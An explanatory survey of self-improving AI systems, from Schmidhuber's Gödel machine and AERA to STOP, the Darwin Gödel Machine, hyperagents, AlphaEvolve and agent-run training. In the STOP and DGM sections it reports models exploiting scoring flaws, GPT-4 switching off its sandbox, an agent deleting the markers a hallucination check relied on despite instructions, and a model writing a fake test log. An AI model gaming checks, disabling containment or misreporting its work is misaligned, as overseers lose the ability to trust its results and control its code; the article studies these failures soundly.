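Schmidhuber's group at IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, tried to build a Gödel machine. By 2013 Bas Steunebrink, a researcher there, had written a language in which a running program can inspect and change itself, but he had not built a machine that could prove a change was worthwhile. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber also helped to design AERA, a system that tries out small additions to its own program and discards the ones that fail. An AERA prototype learned to conduct a simple interview by watching people do it. That was impressive for 2013, but the experiment didn't test whether AERA became better at improving itself.

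### Rewriting the specification

Schmidhuber acknowledged in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006) that nobody had a practical implementation, and that building one would probably require choosing the axioms and proof searcher carefully. In *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (2011), Steunebrink and Schmidhuber found that the specification also had to change. Their paper appeared in the conference volume *Artificial General Intelligence*, which Schmidhuber edited with Kristinn Thórisson and Moshe Looks.

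The original target theorem compares the machine's future with *switchbit* set to 1 and set to 0. It doesn't mention *switchprog*, the program that would make the change, so a prover would have to work out how the two are connected. It also adds up rewards over time steps, which makes the utility function awkward to program, and it leaves unclear how the machine's memory should represent the environment.

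Steunebrink and Schmidhuber dealt with these problems by using continuations. A continuation describes what a program will do next, such as "do A, then do C if B is true and D if it isn't". The machine needn't work out the details of C or D until it knows B. In simplified notation, the expected utility of running continuation *c* from state *s* is

*u*(*s*, *c*) = E[*r*(*s*) + *u*(*s*′, *c*′)]

where *r*(*s*) is the reward in the present state, and *s*′ and *c*′ are the state and continuation after the next instruction. The calculation ends when there is nothing left to run. The machine may rewrite itself at time *t* if it can prove that

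*u*(*s*, {wait until *t*, then run *switchprog*}) > *u*(*s*, {carry on as scheduled}).

The searcher can propose a rewrite, such as an optimisation that compilers already use, and try to prove the inequality before time *t*. It can also derive theorems from the axioms until one has the right form, or combine the two methods, which is why the title includes the word "family".

A scheduler has to divide the computer's time between the searcher and the solver, which works on the user's task. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber suggest giving the searcher a fixed share, such as 50%. They call adding a searcher to an existing program "always harmless", because a computer twice as fast makes up for the lost time. That claim is generous, since a user whose searcher never finds a proof has bought a faster computer and gained nothing.

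### A language for self-inspection

Steunebrink described the state of the work to Luke Muehlhauser in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, a 2013 interview for MIRI. His system, Sleight, translates programs written in Scheme, a dialect of Lisp, and runs them on a virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software. A Sleight program can read and alter its own variables, source code and record of which procedures it is in the middle of running, as well as those of other programs running beside it. A program can easily cripple itself this way, but it can't crash the virtual machine.

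Timing was the harder part. A machine that could adjust itself only at two o'clock each morning would have full access to its own code but little control over when to use that access. Sleight therefore divides all work into tiny blocks and allows an interruption between any two. On an ordinary desktop computer, this gave a program about 50 million chances per second to inspect itself. Normally the inspected program pauses, but Sleight can also let it continue, so that a program can observe the changes its own observation causes.

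Earlier languages of this kind were designed as if they ran on an endless tower of interpreters, each running the one below, so that a program could always move up a level and change the rules it ran under. Sleight achieves the same effect with one interpreter and a stack of saved states. Steunebrink, quoted by Muehlhauser, calls this design a "reflective bungalow".

Steunebrink considered the problem of self-inspection solved, but he was still working on the proofs, encoding Sleight's rules of operation in a form that a program running in Sleight could reason about. Automated provers are usually designed on the assumption that the thing they reason about doesn't change. In a Gödel machine, the prover is part of the program it reasons about, which keeps changing and has limited time. Steunebrink didn't yet know how well existing provers would cope, and he named Löb's theorem as a possible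 further obstacle.

People tried to build a Gödel machine within a decade of its proposal, and did much of the programming before the proofs held them up. The AERA paper of December 2013, whose 13 authors include Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, states that no implementation existed. Chen and colleagues, however, describe the machine in their survey as a theoretical endpoint, proposed decades before any system could plausibly attempt recursive self-improvement.

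### A system that learns from surprise

AERA came from Reykjavik University, where Eric Nivel and Thórisson had already rejected theorem proving. Their 2009 paper *Self-Programming* pointed out that a machine can prove things about its own rewrites only if it has a complete formal description of itself, including its hardware and operating system. They thought that writing such a description was far beyond existing engineering methods, and that computers changed too quickly for anyone to keep it up to date. Sleight partly avoids this objection by running on a simulated computer with very simple rules, but somebody still has to describe the outside world.

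*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013), by Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, describes AERA, the system they built instead. The name stands for Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture, which means roughly that the system produces its own components, acts on its own goals and can inspect its own operation. They intended it to control machinery such as robots and power grids. According to *The Construction of Reality in an AI* (2023), Thórisson held that the architecture of a general AI should grow automatically from a seed rather than be designed mostly by hand.

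AERA's seed is a small hand-written program containing a few permanent goals, called drives, and a few models. The system can't directly observe whether it has satisfied a drive such as "keep operating successfully", so a hand-written model links the drive to something observable, such as a reward from its owner.

A model in AERA is a rule that one pattern of events leads to another. When AERA detects the cause, it predicts the effect, and when the effect is a goal, it makes the cause a subgoal. Simple equations relate the quantities in the two patterns, so a model can, for example, predict an object's next position from its present position and speed.

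AERA builds new models when a prediction fails or a goal succeeds unexpectedly. It goes back through recent events that its existing models don't explain and treats each as a possible cause. These are guesses, based on the rule of thumb that causes come before effects, and AERA tests them by making predictions. A model's reliability is

correct predictions / (all predictions + 1)

so a model that has been right once in one attempt scores 0.5, while one that has been right nine times in nine scores 0.9. When the score falls below a threshold, the other models stop using its predictions, but AERA keeps checking them in case the model recovers. Below a second, lower threshold, AERA deletes the model.

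Nivel and colleagues give the example of learning which buses go to the university. Two yellow number 19 buses with different licence plates go there, while a yellow 14 and a yellow 15 don't. AERA first records the exact buses that worked, then adds a more general condition that accepts any yellow number 19. If later trips confirm that the plate is irrelevant, AERA stops using the narrower conditions and removes them.

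AERA never has time to follow up every possibility. It splits its work into small jobs, most of which apply one model to one input, and starts with those of the highest priority. For a job that makes a prediction,

priority = urgency × likelihood × utility of the model.

Urgency rises as the input's deadline approaches. Likelihood is the product of the reliabilities of the models that led to the input, and a model's utility depends on the most valuable unmet goal it has produced. If an input comes from a chain of three models, each with reliability 0.9, its likelihood is about 0.73. With an urgency of 0.8 and a utility of 0.5, the job's priority is 0.29. AERA keeps recalculating these figures and cancels jobs that no longer matter. It concentrates on its most pressing goals when time is short and explores less promising ideas when it has time to spare.

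### Learning to conduct an interview

For the demonstration, two people talked through a simulated videoconference in which each saw the other as an avatar across a desk. Sensors tracked their heads and arms, and software recognised their words and measured pitch and silences. The AERA prototype, S1, received this information in real time as coordinates and timed words.

Its seed contained commands for moving a hand, grasping, releasing and pointing, and models of their immediate effects. It also contained a few goals, and categories such as colour, object type and speaker's role. One goal was to please the interviewer, and S1 could recognise that it had done so from a "thank you" or a new question. For the harder of the two tasks, the seed also rewarded an interviewer for getting the other person to speak, and an interviewee for speaking.

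| | Moving blocks | Recycling interview |
|---|---|---|
| What the people did | One asked the other to pick up and place cubes and spheres | One asked the other about six objects, their materials and how to recycle them |
| Language | A fixed set of sentence fragments | 100 words, with no grammar supplied |
| Time S1 watched | About 2.5 minutes | About 20 hours |
| Turns S1 watched | About 17 | About 8,000 |
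| Errors afterwards | 0 | 0 |

S1 then took each role in an interview with a person. As interviewer, it asked a series of questions and waited for the answers. As interviewee, it gave suitable replies with the words in the correct order. It looked at and pointed to the objects under discussion, and could pick one up while calling it "this".

One test suggests that S1 did more than replay a script. S1 had seen an interviewer cut in near the end of an interview when time was running out. In the test, the human interviewee deliberately took too long over the first questions, which S1 had never seen anyone do. S1 interrupted because it predicted that the interview would overrun.

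The team judged success by watching tens of minutes of video for each role and found no mistakes. They also used a statistical method that finds sequences of events recurring with similar timing. Questions followed by answers were the most common pattern whether or not S1 took part. Conversations between two people contained more complex patterns, and S1 seemed slightly slower at taking turns.

Nivel and colleagues conclude "without doubt" that S1 had mastered the communication methods it watched. The test was fairly easy, however. S1 watched two of its developers, one of whom was also its partner in the recycling tests. It watched until it could accurately predict all the main types of event, and was then tested in the same kind of interview. The team didn't try it with strangers or on another subject, or compare it with another learning system. The timing analysis shows that S1 took turns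 much as people do, but not that it understood recycling.

AERA also needed 480 times as much observation to learn the recycling interview as to learn to move blocks. Nivel and colleagues attribute this to the much greater variety of sentences in the interview, and accept that it was too early to claim AERA would scale.

### What AERA could and couldn't change

AERA could add and delete models, including models of when to use other models, and could set its own subgoals. It couldn't rewrite its executive, the program that ran everything else. The executive contained the procedures for making predictions, checking them and turning surprises into new models, so AERA's basic way of learning stayed the same.

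The designers also prevented the system from changing how it manages its motivations, because it might then escape their constraints. Lenat added similar protection to EURISKO only after the trouble with H59.

Nivel and colleagues call the self-improvement bounded because the system must serve the mission its designers gave it, can't alter its protected parts, and has limited time, memory and knowledge. They expected it to do its best within those limits, not to find the optimal solution. In Chen and colleagues' survey, "bounded" refers instead to the fixed evaluator.

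AERA's models do affect how it learns. When it searches for the cause of a surprise, it favours events that match its most useful models, so better models can lead it to better candidate causes. AERA can therefore plausibly be called recursive, even though its procedure for building a model from those candidates never improves.

The design also allowed for more direct self-improvement. The executive records its own performance as data that AERA can learn from, and it lets models adjust some of its settings. For example, an overloaded system could learn to discard unreliable models sooner. One copy of AERA could also supervise another. The team had implemented these functions but didn't use them in the interview experiment, so the results provide little evidence about the most recursive part of the design. The team also didn't run a swap test of an experienced S1 against a fresh one.

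Unlike a Gödel machine, AERA supposedly needs no protection against destructive rewrites, because each addition is small and starts with a low reliability score, and AERA removes it if it performs badly. That safeguard is reasonable when AERA is holding a conversation about bottles, but in a power grid a faulty addition could do serious damage before its score fell. Nivel and colleagues concede that AERA's rewrites would be useless in a sufficiently deceptive environment.

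### After 2013

AERA learned only when events didn't match its predictions, and it had trouble with causes it couldn't observe. It also didn't run experiments to fill gaps in its knowledge. The team had tried making a prototype learn from exploratory movements, but they left the technique out of S1 because people had to write the goals for these movements by hand. They planned to automate the technique, and to let AERA compile frequently used chains of models into faster machine code.

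Steunebrink told Muehlhauser that he was hedging his bets by working on both AERA and the Gödel machine. He doubted that anyone could start an "ultimate algorithm" and wait for results. He thought people might have to raise such systems more like children, with a lot of interaction, occasional tests, and corrections.

Nine years later, the emphasis had moved to industrial automation. *The Holon System* (Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel, 2022) cites the AERA paper and defines general intelligence as "work on command". A factory system with this ability could be told to stop assembling one product and immediately start on another, using what it already knew. Like AERA, Holon is designed to work with limited resources and learn from failed predictions. It adds mathematical methods for checking that safety properties still hold when it combines parts of its knowledge. The paper describes the design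 but reports no experiments. *ActPC-Chem* (2024), a proposed AGI design in which rules rewrite other rules, also draws on AERA's self-programming, but treats several of AERA's specific choices about rules, learning and attention as unnecessary.

Steunebrink and colleagues argued that deep learning couldn't deliver work on command, because a network's weights stay fixed once training ends. That objection is weaker now that language-model agents can change their behaviour by editing the harness around a fixed base model.

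## Language-model agents that rewrite their own code

A Gödel machine needs a proof before every rewrite, and nobody found a practical way to supply one. Since 2023, researchers have relied on tests instead. A language model proposes a change to its harness, the program that calls it, and the system keeps the change if the new program does well on a set of tasks. The best-known system of this kind, the Darwin Gödel Machine, raised its score on a standard programming benchmark from 20% to 50% by editing its harness without changing the base model.

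### An improver applied to itself

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) began with a short program called the seed improver. It takes another program and a way of scoring it, asks a language model for better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. The seed improver is also a program, so the researchers had it improve its own code.

This required a way to score improvers. STOP lets an improver work on some practice tasks and averages the results:

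*û*(*I*) = the average of *u*(*I*(*u*, *s*, *L*)) over the tasks

Here *I* is the improver, *L* the language model, *s* a starting solution and *u* the function that scores solutions. Each improver then writes the next one:

*I*ₜ = *I*ₜ₋₁(*û*, *I*ₜ₋₁, *L*)

The practice task used strings of ten bits. A hidden rule labelled each string by whether certain positions contained an odd or even number of 1s. The program had to label new strings based on examples, some of which were mislabelled. With GPT-4 as the language model, the improvers' average score started at about 61% and rose over the first three rounds. GPT-4 wrote improvers that used well-known search methods, such as keeping several of the best attempts and developing each of them. Some resembled techniques for language models that researchers published after GPT-4's training data ended in 2021.

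Weaker models made the improver worse. GPT-3.5 started higher, at 65%, but its average then fell, and only three of its 25 runs gained at least 3%. One method it proposed replaced random pieces of text in a program, which did little damage to a short solution but broke the longer improver. Scores with Mixtral, an openly available model, fell more slowly, partly because most of its edits were trivial.

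Zelikman and colleagues then tried one of GPT-4's better improvers on five new tasks, and it beat the seed improver on all of them. The score rose from 21.2% to 75.1% on a standard logic problem, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on a problem about assigning facilities to locations. This is close to a swap test, since both improvers had the same model and the same starting solutions. It shows that the new improver was better at improving ordinary programs. It may not have been better at improving improvers, and Zelikman and colleagues warn that progress at one doesn't guarantee progress at the other.

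STOP also exploited flaws in its tests. One solution returned its answers in an array of the wrong shape, and the scoring code calculated its accuracy as over 1000%. When the software did not strictly enforce limits on the number of model calls, programs that exceeded the limits scored better, so the improver selected them.

GPT-4 sometimes switched off the sandbox, a restricted environment meant to contain the code it wrote. This happened in 0.42% of 10,000 proposed improvements, compared with 0.12% for GPT-3.5. Adding a warning didn't reduce either rate. The accompanying comments typically gave efficiency as the reason.

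The paper describes STOP as "not full recursive self-improvement" because the language model itself never improves.

### From Gödel Agent to an archive of agents

In 2024, Xunjian Yin and colleagues introduced Gödel Agent, a single program that both solved tasks and edited itself. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it used monkey patching, which means replacing parts of a program while it runs. Gödel Agent improved on several tests of language and reasoning, but getting better at answering questions doesn't necessarily make a program better at editing code.

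Coding agents largely avoid this problem, because editing their own harness is a coding task. The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), from April 2025, could edit its entire codebase. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that SICA's score rose from 17% to 53% on a random sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench measures whether an agent can fix real problems in Python projects, using tests the agent can't see. The Verified version contains only tasks that people have checked.

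Zhang, Hu and colleagues introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) in May 2025. They argue that proving that a change will help is impossible in practice. For example, a new testing tool might seem certain to help a coding agent but confuse the model that has to use it. They therefore let the system try changes and keep a growing archive of the results.

The archive starts with one simple agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the SWE-bench experiment. It has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. Each round then has five steps:

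1. The system picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code, the log of a task it failed, and the hidden tests with their results. It proposes one general improvement, written as a request to a software engineer.
3. The parent makes the change to a copy of its own code. The edited copy is the child.
4. The child attempts ten benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, an agent that solves over 40% and ranks in the top two attempts a further 140.
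5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The choice of parent favours agents that score well and have few working children. If an agent solves a fraction α of its tasks and has *n* working children, its weight is

*w* = 1/(1 + exp(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*)

and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the total for all agents. Suppose an archive has three agents:

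| Agent | Tasks solved | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 24% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 65% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 11% |

Agent B is the most likely parent because A has already had four chances. Even C might produce something useful, since two of the best agent's ancestors in the SWE-bench run scored lower than their own parents.

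Most of the successful changes were practical. One agent added a command that replaces an exact piece of text and fails if the text appears more than once, so it no longer had to overwrite whole files. Many later agents built on it. Others changed their code to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best.

### Scores, comparisons and cost

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of its SWE-bench tasks, up from 20%. On Polyglot, which covers six programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used in the search.

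On the full Polyglot benchmark, however, the best agent scored 30.7%. The starting agent scored 14.2%, almost the same as before, so the full benchmark was no harder. About a third of the apparent gain disappeared, as one would expect after picking the best of many agents on a small test. The paper doesn't report a similar check on unused SWE-bench tasks. But much of the improvement on SWE-bench was real, since the agent evolved there scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which it had never seen.

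Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the highest scorer as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The third row bears most directly on recursion. When the original agent made all the edits, progress was good at first but soon tapered off. Letting improved agents do the editing added about ten percentage points on each benchmark. Three runs of the full DGM on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of only 2.3 points, so the difference on that benchmark is probably not due to chance.

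The versions didn't have equal budgets, though. A full SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, whereas a run with a permanent editor or without the archive cost about $10,000. It isn't clear how much more the cheaper versions would have improved with another $12,000, although the one with a permanent editor had already slowed down.

### A fake test log and a defeated check

When its input became very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call and its result as ordinary text. In one log it reported that six tests had passed and explained what each had verified, although it had not run any tests. Zhang and colleagues classify this as hallucination, and in a separate experiment they asked the DGM to fix it.

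To detect fake tool calls, the harness added special markers to its log whenever a tool ran. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Agents could score up to 2 for avoiding fake calls and using real tools. Over 150 rounds, one agent reached 1.67 through legitimate changes, such as deleting reports of tool calls that had never happened.

Another agent scored a perfect 2 after two modifications. It had removed the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. This stopped the check from finding fakes without fixing the underlying problem.

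Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code because the agents cheated this way more often when they could see it. Hiding it wasn't enough, since the check relied on a log that the agents could still edit. The DGM paper suggests a remedy like Lenat's for EURISKO, a part of the system that can't be modified and that could evaluate the rest and stop it.

The paper concludes that a measure stops being reliable once a system optimises for it, an observation known as Goodhart's law. The researchers inspected the logs of the main experiments and found no answers copied from the hidden tests, even though o1 had seen those tests. Sakana AI, the Tokyo company that helped build the DGM, has since opened a laboratory for recursive self-improvement. In its announcement, the company reports failures including changes that pass benchmarks but fail in real use, and agents that find ways around their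 constraints.

### Choosing agents by their descendants

The DGM is built on the assumption that an agent with a high benchmark score will also produce good descendants. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that this is often untrue. The measures that the DGM and SICA use to pick parents correlated at only 0.27 to 0.44 with the success of the parents' descendants.

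The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) scores an agent by its clade, the biologist Julian Huxley's term for an ancestor and all its descendants. The score is the share of tests that the whole clade has passed. Suppose each agent takes 50 tests. Agent X passes 30 and its two children pass ten each, while Y passes only 20 but its children pass 28 and 27. X's clade has passed 50 of 150 tests, or 33%, and Y's has passed 75 of 150, or 50%. HGM would therefore usually pick Y, although X itself passed more tests. The choice is partly random, especially early on, so that clades with few results are still picked sometimes.

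HGM also tests agents one task at a time, so it can move on to a more promising agent if a child keeps failing. The DGM can run dozens of tests on a child that has failed its first nine.

With GPT-5 mini as the base model, HGM solved 34 of 60 sampled SWE-bench tasks (56.67%), while the two earlier systems solved 30 (50%) and 32 (53.33%). The two-task lead over the better of these systems could easily be luck. HGM also used 2.38 times less processor time, which is a more impressive result. With GPT-5, the agent it produced matched the best officially checked human-designed agents on another set of tasks.

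Wang and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, prove that a system that knew the true potential of every clade could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The theorem assumes that proofs use no resources, that tests are repeatable and that only the final agent matters. Schmidhuber's original design assumed none of this, so HGM addresses a much easier problem.

### Making the improvement procedure editable

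Later systems changed other parts of the process. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which a reviewer agent assesses work before the full benchmark is run and evolves along with the coding agent. Zhou and colleagues explain that the machine in *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compares how agents from separate lineages handled the same task and uses the differences to guide its edits.

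*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* reports that the Mendel system scored 78.3% on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 93.3% on Polyglot, far higher than HGM. But Mendel used a newer base model, Qwen3.6, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from its search method.

In the DGM, o1 diagnoses the agent's failures by following instructions that people wrote, and neither o1 nor the instructions can change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed this restriction. A hyperagent is a program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which modifies the program and can therefore rewrite itself.

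In coding, hyperagents gained about as much as the DGM, improving from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark. Their advantage was much larger in predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper. Hyperagents reached 71% accuracy, while a version that kept the original meta agent throughout scored zero. The original DGM also scored zero, though it reached 59% after people adapted its instructions to the task.

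The zeros are misleading because the starting agent failed to give its answers in the required format. Part of the improvement was learning to submit an answer, which the base model could presumably have done from the start with better instructions.

In the most useful experiment, the team moved hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and on designing rewards for a simulated robot to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Each meta agent then had 50 rounds to improve a task agent but could not change itself. All the task agents scored about zero at the start.

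| Meta agent | Task agent | Gain in grading accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.0 |
| Original | Evolved | 0.10 |
| Evolved | Original | 0.62 |
| Evolved | Evolved | 0.63 |

The evolved meta agents were clearly better at making improvements, even in an unfamiliar field. They had added code to track the scores of earlier versions and save notes about what had worked. In one note, an agent wrote that version 55 of a paper reviewer was accurate but too harsh, while version 64 was more balanced, and recommended combining their strengths.

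The format problem still accounts for part of the gain. When the team started from a good human-designed grader, 200 rounds raised its accuracy on the full benchmark only from 56.1% to 60.1%.

Meta agents from the hand-adapted DGM gained nothing in the same test. This suggests that the DGM doesn't learn general methods of improvement, but the test was about mathematics, so the DGM may still get better at editing coding agents.

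### Are these systems recursive?

The case for calling these agents recursive is fairly strong. Improved DGM agents edit their own code and get better results than the original agent would. The hyperagents' swap test also shows that a later improver does better than an earlier one when both start from the same point. Using a fixed benchmark doesn't rule out recursion, because the benchmark only scores the changes that the agents propose.

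A more serious objection is that the base model is frozen. It writes every edit, so a large part of the improver never gets better. The DGM also depends on o1 to suggest what to change, and even in the main hyperagent experiments, a fixed rule chooses the parents. These systems therefore improve part of their improver, and hyperagents improve a larger part than the DGM does.

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) gives a theoretical version of the objection. If the model and other resources stay the same, a single fixed program with access to them could simulate everything the DGM does, including its changes to its own improver. Self-editing therefore can't expand the kinds of problems the system can solve in principle. The argument doesn't establish how much faster or more reliable the system could become.

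The gains appear to level off. In mathematics grading, previously evolved meta agents that could no longer change reached 0.63 after 50 rounds, while previously evolved hyperagents that could keep rewriting themselves reached only 0.64 after 200. Hyperagents that started from scratch reached 0.61 in 200 rounds, which was not a statistically significant difference from the evolved hyperagents. Earlier experience gave the evolved hyperagents a head start but no clear lasting advantage. *Hyperagents* points out that gains get harder as scores rise, and acknowledges that its results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". Nobody has reported whether the DGM would keep improving in much longer runs.

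Whether the improvements carry over to other base models depends on the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues put different models into the DGM's starting and evolved harnesses:

| Benchmark | Base model | Starting harness | Evolved harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

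The SWE-bench harness greatly improved Claude 3.7 Sonnet's performance, even though it had evolved with an older model. The Polyglot harness, which had evolved with o3-mini, raised the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet by only about one point each. Replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the original harness raised the Polyglot score from 14.2% to 32.0%, slightly more than the entire DGM run achieved.

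Zhang and colleagues accept that better models may make some harness improvements unnecessary, though they expect tools such as external memory to remain useful. Their framework would also let an agent rewrite the code that trains its base model, but they left this for later because such training takes a lot of computing power.

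## AI systems that improve the training of AI models

Some systems work directly on how models are trained, unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that runs on the Gemini language model and cut Gemini's training time by about 1%. In 2026, AI agents tuned the training code of a small model and handled the later stages of training for a much larger one. In most cases, however, the system improved a different model from the one it ran on.

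### AlphaEvolve's loop

AlphaEvolve edits programs. A user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that runs the program and returns one or more scores. The cycle, as Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe it in *AlphaEvolve*, has five steps:

1. The system picks a parent program from its database, along with some other earlier programs for inspiration.
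2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and any background the user has provided.
3. A Gemini model replies with edits, each giving a piece of existing code and its replacement.
4. The system applies the edits and scores the new program with the evaluation function.
5. Promising programs go into the database, where they can become parents.

AlphaEvolve uses two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash is faster and lets the system try many ideas, while Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally suggests better ones. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of proposals, whereas its predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions, so it can spend about 100 hours of computing on testing a single program. This matters for work on training because testing a new training method may require training a model with it.

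AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The previous record, 49, came from a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969. AlphaEvolve started with an ordinary optimisation program and improved it until that program found the new method. The changes included replacing the Adam optimiser with AdamW and adding random noise. So AlphaEvolve can improve a search procedure, although the one it improved here was not the procedure AlphaEvolve itself runs on.

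An optional feature lets AlphaEvolve change part of the process it uses to make improvements. The language model can suggest instructions for future prompts, and the system evolves these instructions in a separate database. It does not change the evolutionary procedure or the evaluation function, which people wrote.

Writing the evaluation function can take a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve's use in mathematics, found that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would guide the system to valid solutions.

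### What a 23% faster kernel is worth

Google DeepMind's announcement of AlphaEvolve (2025) reports that the system found a better way to split up large matrix multiplications. This sped up an important Gemini kernel (a small, heavily used routine that runs on a chip) by 23% and reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%.

The second figure is so much smaller because the kernel accounted for only a small part of training. If a kernel takes up a share *p* of the training time, and a change removes a fraction *f* of the kernel's time, then

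reduction in total training time = *p* × *f*.

Here 0.01 = *p* × 0.23, so *p* is about 4.3%. This assumes that "23%" means 23% less time. If the kernel instead did 23% more work per second, its running time fell by 1 − 1/1.23, or 18.7%, and *p* is about 5.3%. The 1% is also rounded, so the real share could be anywhere from about 2% to 8%.

Suppose the share was 4.3% and AlphaEvolve could keep reducing the kernel's time by 23%, round after round:

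| Rounds | Kernel's time, compared with the original | Total training time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 59% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 27% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 7% | 4.0% |
| No limit | 0% | 4.3% |

A system that speeds up one kernel can't save more time than that kernel originally took, a limit computer scientists call Amdahl's law. To make training much faster, the system would have to improve many parts of the process or find a learning method that needs less training.

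The same limit applies to Meta's KernelEvolve, which also writes kernels automatically. *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports speeds 1.5 to 2 times higher on production workloads, a much larger local gain than Google's. But doubling the speed of a routine that takes 4.3% of the total time would still save only 2.2% of the total.

AlphaEvolve also cut kernel tuning from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments, and KernelEvolve cut kernel development from weeks to hours. These time savings may matter more for self-improvement than the 1%, because they also make the next kernel quicker to improve.

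AlphaEvolve also wrote a program that schedules jobs in Google's data centres. The program recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity worldwide, only some of which goes to training AI. By May 2025 it had been in use for over a year.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a core part of the company's infrastructure. Engineers regularly used it in designing the next generation of TPU chips, and one of its circuit designs went into the silicon. In two days, it found better rules for what to keep in a cache, a store of frequently needed data; similar work had taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models.

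Klarna's gain is far bigger than Gemini's, perhaps because Google's engineers had already optimised Gemini thoroughly. The 2026 account gives no new figure for Gemini's total training time, so it doesn't show whether the original 1% gain has grown.

### Autoresearch and its 700 experiments

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, described autoresearch, a much simpler system that uses a coding agent to improve the training of a small language model. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that the training program is only 630 lines long.

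The agent makes a change, trains the model for up to five minutes, and measures how well it predicts text it hasn't trained on. According to *The Dawn of Autonomous ML*, the agent keeps the change if this score improves and otherwise reverses it. In two days the agent ran about 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped.

Some of the 20 changes may have looked useful only by chance. Random noise alone would produce about six new records in 700 useless changes, by the calculation that Zihan Chen and colleagues used for 99. But Karpathy also applied all 20 to a larger model, which then reached the quality of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, in 1.80 hours instead of 2.02. That 11% reduction is better evidence because the agent hadn't tuned its changes on that model, though it doesn't show which changes were responsible.

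Critics objected that Karpathy had rediscovered part of AutoML. He replied that older architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", since autoresearch uses a language model that can write any code, learn from earlier experiments and look things up online. These abilities make the search more powerful, but they don't make autoresearch recursive. As Kahn points out, the agent works on a different and much smaller model, so it gets no better at research when that model improves.

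Karpathy expects every leading laboratory to adopt the method, using groups of agents to test ideas on small models and move the best ideas to larger ones. If they do, the agents could eventually improve the models they run on. He accepts that this is "a lot more complex at scale" but considers it ordinary engineering.

### Post-training without a human in the loop

Autoresearch benefits greatly from experiments that take little compute. Such experiments are much harder to get in the post-training of a large model, the stage that turns a pretrained network into a useful assistant or specialist. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He et al., 2026) describes an Amazon system that post-trained Nemotron, a 30-billion-parameter model, for an NVIDIA competition on logic puzzles. The system ran for several weeks without human intervention. On 1 June 2026, its score of 0.86 placed it eighth among roughly 4,000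 entries. The best human entry scored 0.87.

Each of the four rounds used eight identical coding agents. One trained the model with the original recipe to show how much scores varied by chance, while the other seven each explored a different kind of change, such as changing the mix of training data. The agents edited the code, launched training runs, fixed failures and reported their results. A meta agent then rewrote the search policy for the next round, which included recommended settings and a list of approaches that had failed.

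Shi and colleagues first tried giving the agents specialised jobs, as in a human research team. That failed because the agents kept building on one another's unfinished work, and unintended differences accumulated until nobody could tell which change had caused which effect. In the final design, every round starts from the same human-checked code.

The agents had an internal test to guide them, and the competition's public leaderboard provided an external one:

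| Round | Internal score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting code | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

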